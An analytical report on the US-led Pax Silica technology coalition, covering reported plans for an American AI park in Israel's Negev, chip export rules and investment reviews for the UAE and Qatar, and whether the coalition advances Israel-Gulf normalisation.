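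The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency that supports technology companies, made a similar case in May. Its *AI Strategy 2026* (2026) says that access to advanced AI resources increasingly depends on alliances such as Pax Silica, and that joining early allows Israel to secure what its technology sector needs. This is a reasonable hope, but the January statement doesn't mention export licences or reserve any chips for Israel.

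Israel also wanted relief from the 17 per cent American tariff that Trump had set on its exports. Those negotiations continued after the visit, and the statement doesn't cover them. The partnership did fit another aim of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who wanted to end American military aid within a decade and replace it with joint investment and projects.

### Fort Foundry One

On January 26 Globes reported that Askal and Helberg had signed a memorandum of understanding that included a technology park called Fort Foundry One. Globes' *US tech park in Negev may have nuclear power plant* says the newspaper had obtained the text. Israel would set aside 16,000 dunams (16 square kilometres) in the Negev desert or near the Gaza Strip.

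The United States would lease the land for 99 years, run the park day to day and provide most of the investment, but the land would remain under Israeli sovereignty. American and Israeli companies would work there side by side on chip production, advanced computing and AI. Israel would complete all licences and permits within 120 days, which Globes describes as much faster than normal for a project of this size.

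In the memorandum, the two governments also say they want companies in the park to develop AI without ideological bias or "social engineering agendas". This reflects the Trump administration's complaint that large technology companies build political bias into their models. Globes adds that the India-Middle East-Europe Economic Corridor, the trade route Washington had just endorsed again in Abu Dhabi, would carry data and energy for the park.

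#### How firm is the evidence?

None of the park's terms appear in the published joint statement.

| Term | In the published statement? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 dunams in the Negev or near Gaza | No | Globes' account of the memorandum |
| 99-year lease to the United States | No | Globes' account of the memorandum |
| American management and most of the investment | No | Globes' account of the memorandum |
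| Permits within 120 days | No | Globes' account of the memorandum |
| AI without ideological bias | No | Globes' account of the memorandum |
| Nuclear reactor | No | Raised in talks, according to Globes; the memorandum is vaguer |
| No legal obligations | Yes | Official text; Globes reports a similar clause in the memorandum |

How the memorandum relates to the statement is unclear. Globes lists the memorandum's fields of cooperation as AI, semiconductors, robotics, space, energy and materials science, which are nearly the same as the statement's. The clauses on legal obligations and domestic legislation also match. Globes may therefore have obtained a longer draft of the joint statement, from which negotiators later removed the park. Alternatively, Askal and Helberg may have signed a second document and not published it.

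A signed memorandum would show that both governments intended to build the park, even if it did not legally bind them to, whereas a draft would show only that somebody had proposed it. Globes states that the two men signed. But bne IntelliNews' *US to build AI park and nuclear energy facility in southern Israel* (2026), published the same day and based on the document Globes obtained, says the governments had "allegedly" reached an agreement and would sign it later that month. The Jerusalem ceremony had taken place ten days earlier, so either bne IntelliNews had the timing wrong or it expected another signing.

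Later articles don't settle the matter because they repeat Globes, and some make the plan sound firmer. Globes had reported the reactor only as a possibility that came up in discussions. By February 12, Yurman (2026), in *U.S. Tech Park in Israel May Have a Nuclear Power Plant*, had described an agreement signed on January 16 to build an industrial park that "would use a small modular nuclear reactor".

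A similar project in the Philippines makes the report more believable. In April 2026 the State Department announced a 4,000-acre zone for AI and manufacturing on Luzon, almost exactly the size of Fort Foundry One, according to GMA News' *PH, US plan 4,000-acre industrial hub in Luzon Economic Corridor*. Since 2025, Philippine law has allowed leases of up to 99 years, according to Pacific Forum's *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the economic anchor of the US Philippine alliance* (2026). Helberg's office was evidently interested in large American-backed zones on allied land, and may have used a standard set of terms.

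But Helberg publicly confirmed the Philippine project himself, announcing it on X and later taking more than a dozen American companies to see the site, according to The Next Web's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines*. GMA News reported that the zone was expected to be the first of its kind. If so, Washington did not regard Fort Foundry One as an established project three months after the Jerusalem signing.

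#### The possible nuclear reactor

The memorandum mentions only a "high-intensity energy infrastructure". Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, quotes the website Neutron Bytes as saying that this clearly means small modular reactors, which are compact and can be built largely in factories. That reads too much into the phrase, which could equally describe a large gas-fired power station.

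A large data centre campus would still need a lot of electricity. Engineers measure a data centre's efficiency by dividing the total power it draws by the power its computers use. Hatem Sindi, a power systems researcher quoted in JNS's *Are Israel and the United States planning a joint AI hub*, said that traditional air-cooled centres in Riyadh or Jeddah struggle to get this ratio below 1.8. At that ratio, a centre whose computers use 100 megawatts would draw 180 megawatts, with most of the other 80 going to cooling. The Ashalim Plot B solar thermal plant in the Negev produces 121 megawatts, which would not be enough. A centre in the Negev might be more efficient than one in Riyadh, but a large campus could need several plants of that size.

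A reactor would face a serious diplomatic obstacle because Israel has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept international inspections. Exporting countries generally refuse to sell reactors to a state outside the treaty unless it opens all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. Israel is unlikely to do that, because it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

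Globes suggested avoiding the problem by building the reactor on Israeli territory but operating it under American regulation and supervision. Nobody has tried this in Israel, and the reactor might still count as an export because the land would remain Israeli. Israel has reserved a site for a conventional nuclear power station near Shivta, also in the Negev, but Nuclear Engineering International reports strong local opposition there.

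The idea resurfaced in September, when the American investor Ezra Gardner urged Israel to adopt small reactors for data centres. He discussed it with Israel's energy minister, Eli Cohen, according to Fang (2026) in the Chinese-language news report *投資人看好AI驅動以色列SMR發展 能源轉型成關鍵*. The government had doubts about who would control the reactors' operation. Gardner thought economic need would overcome those doubts, but he would benefit if Israel took his advice, because his investment company owns a stake in Terrestrial Energy, which develops small reactors.

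### Project Spire

In spring 2026, The Wall Street Journal published a second description of an American AI site in the Negev, by Michael Doran and Zineb Riboua of the Hudson Institute, the Washington think tank that had hosted Helberg in January. According to the subheading of their article, *America's Best Bet for a Secure AI Base Is Israel's Negev*, the United States "is looking at sites" in Israel.

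American and Israeli officials were discussing a secure base known in Israel as Project Spire, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of the article. Israel would provide the land on a long lease for American use. The base would have research laboratories, large data centres, its own energy systems and possibly a chip factory. Doran and Riboua saw it as the first in a network of protected sites where American companies and allied researchers could work without exposing their technology to Chinese espionage.

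Even the layout is uncertain. JNS describes a single campus spread over three sites in the western Negev. The Jerusalem Post says Israel proposed three sites, and Atlanta Jewish Times' *U.S. Considering Israel for Innovative AI Center* reports that the United States was evaluating them. The three sites seem more likely to be alternatives, since governments normally compare several locations before choosing one.

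Doran and Riboua may have good sources in both governments, but they were also arguing for Project Spire. When JNS asked the State Department about the project, a spokesperson did not deny it but said the department could not confirm details "at this stage". The opinion article therefore remains the main public source for the project.

#### Is it the same project as Fort Foundry One?

Spire and the plan Globes described are probably the same project, though nobody appears to have confirmed it. Both involve a long American lease in southern Israel for computing, AI development and chips, with a dedicated energy supply. The western Negev borders Gaza, so Spire's three sites could fit Globes' description of the location. Doran and Riboua also cite the January 16 declaration by Helberg and Askal as a possible foundation for Spire. Two separate American bases of this kind in such a small country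 would be surprising.

JNS reports that the land for Spire would be for exclusive American use, while Globes describes companies from both countries working side by side in Fort Foundry One. Accounts of Spire also stress American ownership of inventions and protection from espionage; Globes mentions neither. These differences could reflect changes to one plan between January and spring, or different choices by the people describing it. The JNS article on Spire covers the January ceremony but doesn't mention Fort Foundry One.

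#### Where the plan stood in late 2026

There is no public sign that either government has approved the base, chosen a site or set aside money for it. In mid-September, Euronews' *99 عاماً في النقب* (2026), an Arabic-language article, still treated it as an open question in its headline whether the Negev would become an American base for AI and nuclear energy. The two governments may be negotiating privately, especially if the project involves military technology. But the 120-day limit on permits suggests that the planners wanted to move quickly, and ten months after the Globes report there was apparently no announced site for the limit to apply to.

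Other cooperation continued. In November Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration (Israel National News, *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, 2026). The declaration fits the January statement's section on research security, but signing it didn't require a base in the Negev.

### The arguments over an American-run base

#### Sovereignty

Critics fear that the base would become a closed American enclave inside Israel. Globes reports that the land would remain under Israeli sovereignty, which partly answers this concern. But formal sovereignty doesn't settle who decides which Israelis may enter, whose courts would hear a dispute, or what would happen if the two governments had a serious disagreement. A 99-year lease signed in 2026 would last until 2125.

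JNS also reports a concern that Israel would become more dependent on Washington. Supporters answer that the base would strengthen the alliance and bring investment and jobs to a poorer part of the country. Both could be true, because a large employer brings income to a region and also makes the government reluctant to upset the owner.

The Philippine zone has raised questions about sovereignty too. Pacific Forum contrasts existing Philippine zones, where local laws and courts apply, with an American proposal led by Helberg and the State Department. Israel could reduce the risk by insisting on clear rules about jurisdiction before signing a lease, but no such rules are public.

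#### Ownership of inventions

The plan for Spire would put the most valuable intellectual property, including advanced AI models and new chip designs, under American control. If an Israeli engineer at the base helped design a faster chip, an Israeli company might need permission from an American owner to manufacture it, even though the work took place in Israel.

JNS contrasts this with the Israel-U.S. Binational Industrial Research and Development Foundation, an older programme that encouraged American and Israeli companies to share ownership of what they developed. Doran and Riboua reply that American ownership would let companies expand production in the United States and would create well-paid jobs in both countries. It might also make Washington more willing to bring its most sensitive technology to Israel.

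The reply is stronger on jobs than on ownership. A patent or chip design can earn money for years after a project's wages end, and can give its owner control over who uses it. Israel would be accepting a worse deal than under the older programme unless it received technology or computing power it couldn't get otherwise. The published January statement doesn't cover ownership, so Israel has not publicly accepted these terms.

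#### Loss of talent

A well-funded American base could also draw AI and cybersecurity specialists away from Israeli start-ups and defence agencies. Supporters expect the opposite, because researchers would gain experience and access to computing power not previously available in Israel.

American companies already compete for these workers. More than 400 multinational companies have research centres in Israel, according to JNS, and Nvidia alone employs more than 5,000 people there. The base would intensify this competition and add secrecy. An engineer who leaves an ordinary Nvidia office can take much of what they learned to a new company, but strict American security rules could make that harder for someone who leaves the base.

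#### Could Israel do it alone?

Doron Levin, who runs an Israeli AI cybersecurity company, told JNS that Israel would face new threats if it failed to develop its own capabilities, but that working with the Americans would involve trade-offs. "We need to be clear about whether we can do it ourselves," he said.

The Israeli government is trying to build at least some AI capacity at home. On May 17 it approved a plan to obtain 5,000 advanced AI processors a year through 2032, or about 35,000 if the count starts in 2026. In November Askal presented a more ambitious vision of "technological sovereignty", with 100,000 processors, a quantum computer and a national AI model, according to ערוץ 7's *ישראל נערכת לעידן חדש* (2026), a Hebrew-language report. JNS's *Israel building the foundations of a sovereign AI system* argues that such independence would let Israel negotiate from strength. On this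 view, Israel could still host an American base, and having its own capacity would help it get better terms.

Private companies may provide more computing power than either government plan. On November 30, Nvidia announced plans to install more than 200,000 processors in Israel through 2030 to support start-ups and research, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia unveils plans for AI factory build-out in Israel by 2030* (2026). If Nvidia and its partners deliver them, Israel will have less need to trade land and ownership rights for access to American chips.

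## What do Qatar and the UAE gain from membership, and what must they do in return?

Membership of Pax Silica has given Qatar and the UAE recognition and an offer of help with buying American technology. The benefits they wanted most have mainly come from outside the coalition. In July 2026 the UAE gained much easier access to advanced AI chips through an export rule that does not mention Pax Silica. There is no public sign that membership speeds up American reviews of Gulf investments. The firmest obligations also come from separate agreements on chips, under which the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres.

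### Access to chips

#### How an export licence works

A seller such as Nvidia or a server manufacturer needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to Doha or Abu Dhabi. It applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, and identifies who will receive the chips and who will use them. BIS consults other departments and can then refuse the sale, approve it, or approve it with conditions, such as a limit on quantity or security measures at the data centre.

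The best AI chips formally need a licence for almost any destination, but since May 2025 BIS has enforced this only for certain groups of countries and for companies based in, or owned from, China and a few other places, wherever they operate. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the July rule published in the Federal Register, sets out this policy. One of the groups is countries that raise concerns about missile technology, which has long included Qatar and included the UAE until July 2026. A seller therefore needed a licence to send the chips to either country but not to Japan.

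#### What the UAE already had

The US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership dates from May 2025, seven months before Pax Silica began. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it created a way for American companies to export advanced chips to American companies in the UAE and to trusted Emirati companies, under extra security requirements.

The partnership set a policy, but exporting the chips still required licences. Hancock (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* that the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to both G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain in November 2025.

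The 35,000 chips were a small start compared with the UAE's plans. A project that Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026 pairs about 27,000 processors with up to 84 megawatts of capacity, or roughly 3.1 kilowatts each. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would use about 109 megawatts. The UAE's planned Abu Dhabi campus would have 5,000 megawatts, enough for about 1.6 million chips. The ratio varies between chips and data centres, but the UAE clearly entered 2026 needing many more approvals.

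#### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of two groups of countries of concern and into the group it treats most favourably. Some buyers in the UAE can now receive advanced chips without a licence.

| Recipient in the UAE | Does the seller need a licence for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No, until April 6, 2027 |
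| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the approved list |

According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), a note from a law firm, BIS has to approve each company by name before it can get AI chips and other controlled goods licence-free under the rule. Some press reports had suggested that the whole country was exempt. An Emirati start-up that isn't on the list gains nothing directly, although it could rent computing power from a company that is.

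A company can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. This is one point where good relations with Helberg's department might help an Emirati applicant.

The rule does not limit how many chips approved companies can import. BIS expects to receive about 50 fewer licence applications a year, including those for other affected goods such as military equipment and satellites, but a single application can cover thousands of chips. Neither government seems to have published a count of deliveries, so it is hard to say how much they have increased.

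#### Did membership make the difference?

Membership probably played a small part at most in the US decision to ease export controls for the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives several reasons for the decision, including the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The announcement bases the chip approvals on the May 2025 AI agreement, and neither it nor the rule mentions Pax Silica.

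Press reports also focused on the war. Freifeld's (2026) Reuters report, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, pointed to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy towards Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the chips as a reward for military help.

Qatar joined Pax Silica two days before the UAE, but it did not benefit from the July rule and had to wait until November for its own chip deal. If membership had been the deciding factor, Washington would presumably have treated the two countries more alike.

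Joining may still have helped the UAE informally, since officials deciding whether to trust a buyer could reasonably consider its government's record of cooperation. The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the July decision "affirms and advances decades" of cooperation in technology, security, trade and investment, according to Aletihad's *UAE welcomes US decision to ease export controls* (2026). Six months of Pax Silica membership would be a small part of that history.

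### The Abu Dhabi campus

Many of the chips are meant for the UAE-US AI Campus, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025. G42 is building it and will operate it with American companies. The original plan was for five gigawatts of data centres on a 10-square-mile (26-square-kilometre) site, powered by nuclear, solar and gas, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

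The department says this computing capacity is reserved for American "hyperscalers" (very large cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, so the UAE will not have free use of all of it. Qatar's deal similarly sets aside two-thirds of its chips for data centres run by American companies. Both countries gain a new industry and computing power close to home, but American companies will control much of it.

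The first phase in Abu Dhabi is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the planned campus, were due to start running in 2026. That was still the target in late October, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. By early December, G42 and its partners had apparently not announced that the first 200 megawatts were running.

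In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was likely to spread the remaining data centres across the country because of the war with Iran. Its report, which The Straits Times carried as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), cited six unnamed people. Reuters couldn't establish how close the new plan was to being final or how it would affect costs and deadlines.

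G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" but that the details were under continuous review. Both accounts could be true, since Reuters' sources expected the first phase to go ahead with some extra protection. Nvidia also said its plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

Pax Silica had little to do with starting the campus project. Its main contribution so far may be diplomatic, since Helberg and Al Hajeri acknowledged "significant progress" on the campus at their January dialogue.

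### Faster investment reviews

At the Abu Dhabi signing, Al Hajeri said that the UAE, as a trusted partner, could "fast-track" investments through CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Faster review would matter to both Gulf states because their governments own many of their large investors. A state-controlled fund generally has to notify CFIUS before it buys a large stake in an American business that handles critical technology, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

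A full review can take 45 days, followed by an investigation of another 45 days and, in rare cases, 15 days for the president to decide. A foreign investor can lose a deal because of the delay. A start-up that needs money within a month may prefer an American fund that can pay immediately, even if a Gulf fund offers better terms.

#### The Known Investor programme

The US government was working on a faster process before Pax Silica existed. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a fast track for investors from "specified allied and partner sources", provided they avoided partnerships with America's adversaries. Three months later the Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, announced plans for a pilot programme and a "Known Investor" portal. The portal would let CFIUS collect information about regular investors before they filed deals, so that officials would not have to start from the beginning each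 time.

Emirati officials welcomed the pilot at the January dialogue, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The joint statement covers the pilot under financial cooperation and Pax Silica under a different heading, and does not link the two.

Governments join Pax Silica, whereas the Known Investor programme examines individual investors, including their owners and their ties to countries such as China. Mubadala and MGX could therefore be treated differently even though both are from Abu Dhabi. No published rule appears to make Pax Silica membership a requirement for the programme or give members an advantage in it.

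CFIUS does grant one privilege based on nationality. Since 2020, some of its rules have not applied to qualifying investors from a few close allies, though it can still review their takeovers. Washington evidently kept this list of allies separate from Pax Silica's. Canada was one of the first countries on the CFIUS list, but Pax Silica left it out, as Bean noted after the coalition's June summit.

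Al Hajeri's remark is better read as an expectation than as a description of a rule. He may have been speaking about the UAE's general standing in Washington or have expected the Treasury to take membership into account later. The National paraphrased his remark without giving his exact words.

### The concierge service

On February 19, 2026, the State Department announced a pilot "concierge" service to help Pax Silica signatories buy American AI products. The service would give governments and companies advice and practical support through the department's network of about 270 embassies and other posts, according to Edwards (2026), in *State Department Launches AI Export ‘Concierge’ Pilot for Pax Silica Partners*.

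The service covers software, hardware, and data centres' power and cooling systems. A Qatari company planning a small data centre, for example, might ask the American embassy in Doha to introduce it to suppliers and explain which parts need an export licence. The department also wanted to promote cryptographic verification, which uses digital signatures to check that equipment or software is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it.

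The service could save time for a buyer with little experience of the American market. It would probably help G42 and Qatar's national AI company, QAI, less, because they already deal with the largest American suppliers. It offers advice and logistics but no discounts or licences, so buyers would still have to get any approval they need from BIS.

There seems to be no public record of Qatar, the UAE or any other member buying anything through the service. Embassies may have handled requests privately, and companies have little reason to publicise routine help. But without a reported user or sale, it is impossible to tell whether the pilot has achieved anything.

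The same day, the department announced a second programme that favours members. It offered up to $200 million to make AI-ready smartphones more affordable in the Indo-Pacific, with priority for phone manufacturers based in Pax Silica countries. This priority is a clearer advantage than the concierge service because it affects who receives money. However, it is more likely to help a manufacturer such as South Korea's Samsung than a company in the Gulf.

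### What the two countries must do in return

The Pax Silica Declaration's promises to protect sensitive technology aren't binding. The chip agreements give Washington more influence, because it can refuse a licence or remove a company from the approved list.

#### The conditions for chips

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips and other technology, Reuters reported in an article in The Straits Times. It also agreed to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Reuters doesn't explain how the two governments define "AI ties". A ban on Chinese chips in the Abu Dhabi campus would be much easier to check than a ban on all contact between Emirati and Chinese researchers.

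In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to make "matching investments" in AI infrastructure in the United States. The UAE is therefore paying for access both by buying the chips and by helping to finance data centres in America.

G42 and Core42 face a more unusual condition. According to the Federal Register, their automatic approval ends on April 6, 2027, unless BIS changes the date, and they will have to apply to keep their status if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. The rule doesn't define that phrase, which could mean anything from moving a legal headquarters to changing the owners. Changing the owners would be a major concession for a company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser.

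Qatar's chip deal has security conditions too, but less is publicly known about whether Qatar made a promise on China like the UAE's. Washington announced the deal only in late November, so it is too early to judge how strictly BIS will enforce it.

#### The San Francisco Declaration

Israel, Qatar and the UAE were among the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on November 15, 2026, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

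Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that the text establishes a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive and why they need protection. The signatories treat that protection as a shared effort, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

A common understanding can be useful even if it isn't a law. Suppose Japan restricts exports of a chipmaking machine, while another member treats a similar machine as ordinary factory equipment. A Chinese buyer can go to the second country. If both members agree that the machine is sensitive, they can at least start to coordinate their controls.

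The declaration proposes five working groups, on:

- policy frameworks;
- the adoption of AI;
- cooperation on supply chains;
- security hubs;
- resilience.

The Pax Silica agreement imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). So Qatar and the UAE did not have to block any particular sale to China when they signed. The working groups could later recommend stricter rules, but each government would presumably still have to adopt them.

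Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questions how Washington would finance, carry out and monitor the commitments. It mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. The cargo project shows how protection might work in practice, since port inspectors could catch chips shipped with false papers. No similar project for the Gulf appears to be public.

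#### The Nvidia crisis

The signing took place during a crisis at Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips to the Gulf. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after an affair with a Chinese businesswoman raised national security concerns. She was reportedly also spying for Beijing, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Jensen Huang Resigns from Nvidia after Affair* (2026). By November 23 Nvidia had reinstated him, and Digital Journal's *AI and spies* (2026), a timeline of the scandal, still described the woman only as a suspected spy.

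The crisis mattered in the Gulf partly because Huang had built personal relationships with the region's leaders. Cabral (2026) reports in *How Jensen Huang's exit could reshape the AI power game* that analysts thought AI diplomacy could become harder without him. They also thought he was unlikely to return, but he was back within days of the article.

Two experts interviewed by Hancock before the reinstatement expected existing contracts to survive. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute noted that the deals with G42 and Humain rested on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment predicted that Nvidia would pay more attention to compliance and announce fewer spectacular deals. By November 19, Nvidia had reported no crisis-related changes to its Gulf deals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s CEO Transition Puts Gulf Deals and China Strategy in Focus* (2026).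 Four days later the Commerce Department announced Qatar's chip deal, so the scandal evidently didn't stop new approvals.

The scandal may have its longer-lasting effect in Congress, where it strengthened calls for tighter controls on chip exports. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, urged Congress to pass several bills on the subject. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wanted export controls included in the annual defence bill. If Congress passes these measures, the Gulf states could face stricter conditions whatever their standing in Pax Silica.

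### Could American technology reach China through the Gulf?

American lawmakers were worried about this before Pax Silica existed. In 2025 some of them warned that chip exports to the Gulf could give China indirect access, pointing to the UAE's mixed loyalties and G42's past ties with Chinese organisations, RUSI reported. There are three main ways it could happen:

- **Resale:** a buyer in the Gulf could secretly send chips on to China.
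- **Remote access:** a Chinese company could rent computing power in a Gulf data centre, perhaps through a company registered elsewhere, without moving any chips.
- **Loss of know-how:** someone with access to a data centre could copy an AI model or pass on details of how to run a large cluster.

Resale is probably easier to detect in a large data centre than in a network of small dealers, because Nvidia's most powerful systems come in racks that weigh more than a tonne and an inspector can count them. Counting does not detect misuse through remote access, which leaves every chip in place, so the operator has to know who its customers really are. Copying a model may leave no physical trace.

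The July rule reopened the argument, with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacking it and calling for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the risks to national security, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. MGX also invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, according to the same report. The investment gives critics reason to ask whether business interests influenced the promise of favourable treatment for MGX, but it isn't evidence that they did, or that MGX would pass chips to China.

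American officials reply that they have safeguards. The Federal Register describes the UAE as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade, and says BIS stations an export control officer there and works with the authorities to stop smuggling networks. Controls on dangerous uses and users also still apply after approval. A seller that learns a shipment is really for a forbidden buyer may still need a licence, even if G42 is the official recipient.

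The UAE promised in 2025 to prevent diversion, control access to the technology, and work with Washington on stronger checks of customers' identities. A month after the UAE joined Pax Silica, G42 made a proposal for tracking American chips that addresses the same concern. According to RUSI, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, dismissed the fears as "naïve" and argued that closer ties with trusted Gulf partners were worth the risk. But OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE and benefits if chip exports continue.

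These safeguards are reasonable, but the July rule removed one of them. A licence application lets BIS examine a sale before the chips leave, and approved companies no longer need one. BIS therefore has to rely more on its original judgement of the company and on later checks. It doesn't appear to have published results of inspections in the UAE, which would be the best evidence of whether those checks work.

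## Has a shared framework brought Israel and the Gulf states closer?

There is little sign that Pax Silica has brought Israel and Qatar closer. By early December 2026 they still had no diplomatic relations, and no joint project between them appears to be public. Israel and the UAE did work together more closely in 2026, but they had established relations in 2020, and the most important part of their cooperation in 2026 was military, in response to the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28. The war also damaged data centres in the Gulf and led the UAE to reconsider how it builds them.

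### Helberg's argument

Helberg wanted Pax Silica to help expand the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements by which the UAE, Bahrain and later other states normalised relations with Israel. Normalisation means establishing official diplomatic relations. He explained his reasoning soon after the tour, in an interview for Jewish Insider's *Jacob Helberg is betting AI will be a bridge*. It has three steps:

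1. Israel and Qatar have signed the same document, and have thereby agreed that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies".
2. People who do business together find and create interests in common.
3. Those interests prepare the way for peace, economic integration and more normalisation agreements.

His confidence in the third step varied. In Abu Dhabi on January 14 he had said that the shared framework "effectively fast-tracks" normalisation, but in the interview he called this only a "hope". He was more confident again in his February 24 testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026). He said the coalition had accomplished what "traditional diplomacy could not", and spoke of "a new road toward normalization", according to Jewish Insider's *Jacob Helberg*.

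Helberg doesn't seem to have made this argument at either of the ceremonies where it would have mattered most. Reports of the Doha signing don't quote him on Israel. In Jerusalem four days later, he called AI, semiconductors and other technologies "the pillars of a new kind of peace", but didn't mention Qatar or any other Gulf state. He reasoned that resilience produces innovation, which produces strength, which produces peace. This is closer to an argument for deterrence, since a strong country can be safe from its neighbours without doing business with them.

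### One text, signed separately

Israel and Qatar signed the same declaration separately with the United States, Israel in Washington in December and Qatar in Doha a month later. The declaration doesn't require a member to recognise, trade with or even talk to every other member. The ranking of supply chains above ideologies was Helberg's own interpretation and isn't in the text.

He also called this the first time the two countries had signed the same document. Taken literally, that is wrong, since both signed the Paris climate agreement in 2016 and both belong to the World Trade Organization. But a small American-led technology coalition is more selective than either, so Qatar's willingness to join one that includes Israel is still meaningful.

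### Does business change politics?

The UAE's experience offers some support for the second step. Daniel Shapiro, a former US ambassador to Israel, told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that the Abraham Accords formalised covert relationships that the governments had built for mutual security and economic benefit. Trade between Israel and its Emirati, Bahraini and Moroccan partners has steadily expanded since the Accords, according to his *Prepared Testimony before the House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026). All of these relationships survived the war in Gaza.

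Helberg said that during his trip he had seen "nascent collaboration" between the UAE and Israel on technology. Pax Silica may help such partnerships grow, but some began several years before it. In 2021, less than a year after normalisation, the Emirati company G42 announced an AI joint venture with Rafael, an Israeli arms manufacturer.

He was also struck by how comfortable business people in the region were with "compartmentalizing politics". This supports his case less than it seems to, because companies that can keep politics out of their dealings can trade for years without changing the region's politics.

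Qatar's history suggests that commercial ties with Israel may not lead to diplomatic relations or survive a political dispute. Israel opened a trade office in Doha in 1996, but the two countries still had no diplomatic relations when Qatar closed it in January 2009 because of an earlier war in Gaza.

AI supply chains may do even less to bring the two countries together, because an American company is usually the intermediary. Nvidia develops much of its networking equipment in Israel. A Qatari data centre that buys a complete Nvidia system could therefore depend on Israeli engineering without anyone in Doha having to sign a contract with an Israeli company. Both countries would benefit from the sale.

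The investments that Helberg promised in Doha were between Qatar and the United States, and he didn't announce an Israeli partner for any of them. Israeli and Qatari officials may have discussed business privately. They have dealt with each other without formal relations before, but those contacts came from Qatar's role as a key intermediary between Israel and Hamas during the war in Gaza, not from a shared supply chain.

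### Membership and recognition

Among the Gulf states, membership of Pax Silica does not go together with recognition of Israel. Of four Gulf states, one has done both, one has only joined Pax Silica, one has only recognised Israel, and one has done neither.

| Country | Diplomatic relations with Israel? | Pax Silica signatory? |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Yes, since 2020 | Yes, since January 2026 |
| Bahrain | Yes, since 2020 | No, as of June 2026 |
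| Qatar | No | Yes, since January 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No |

This shows that a government can join the coalition without recognising Israel, and vice versa. Qatar already had whatever status membership offers, so it did not need to make a further concession to Israel to get it. But this doesn't disprove Helberg's theory, because shared business could take many years to affect diplomacy.

#### Why Qatar is a hard case

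Israeli aircraft struck Hamas figures in Doha on September 9, 2025, four months before Helberg's visit. The attack killed a Qatari security guard, and Qatar scaled back its mediation. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later expressed regret to Qatar's prime minister at the Trump administration's urging. Jewish Insider reports that Israeli and American officials remain wary of Qatar because it hosts Hamas officials and supports movements such as the Muslim Brotherhood.

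Qatar's decision to sign so soon after the attack could support Helberg's view that its government puts business ahead of ideology. A simpler explanation is that Qatari officials saw the declaration as an agreement with Washington. That would fit their public accounts of the signing, which covered technology and trade but not Israel.

No Qatari official appears to have publicly endorsed the idea that Pax Silica leads to normalisation. Qatar has long said that its recognition of Israel depends on a settlement that gives the Palestinians a state. Helberg's three steps don't include the Palestinians. This is probably the biggest gap in his argument, because a joint data centre would not remove Qatar's stated reason for withholding recognition.

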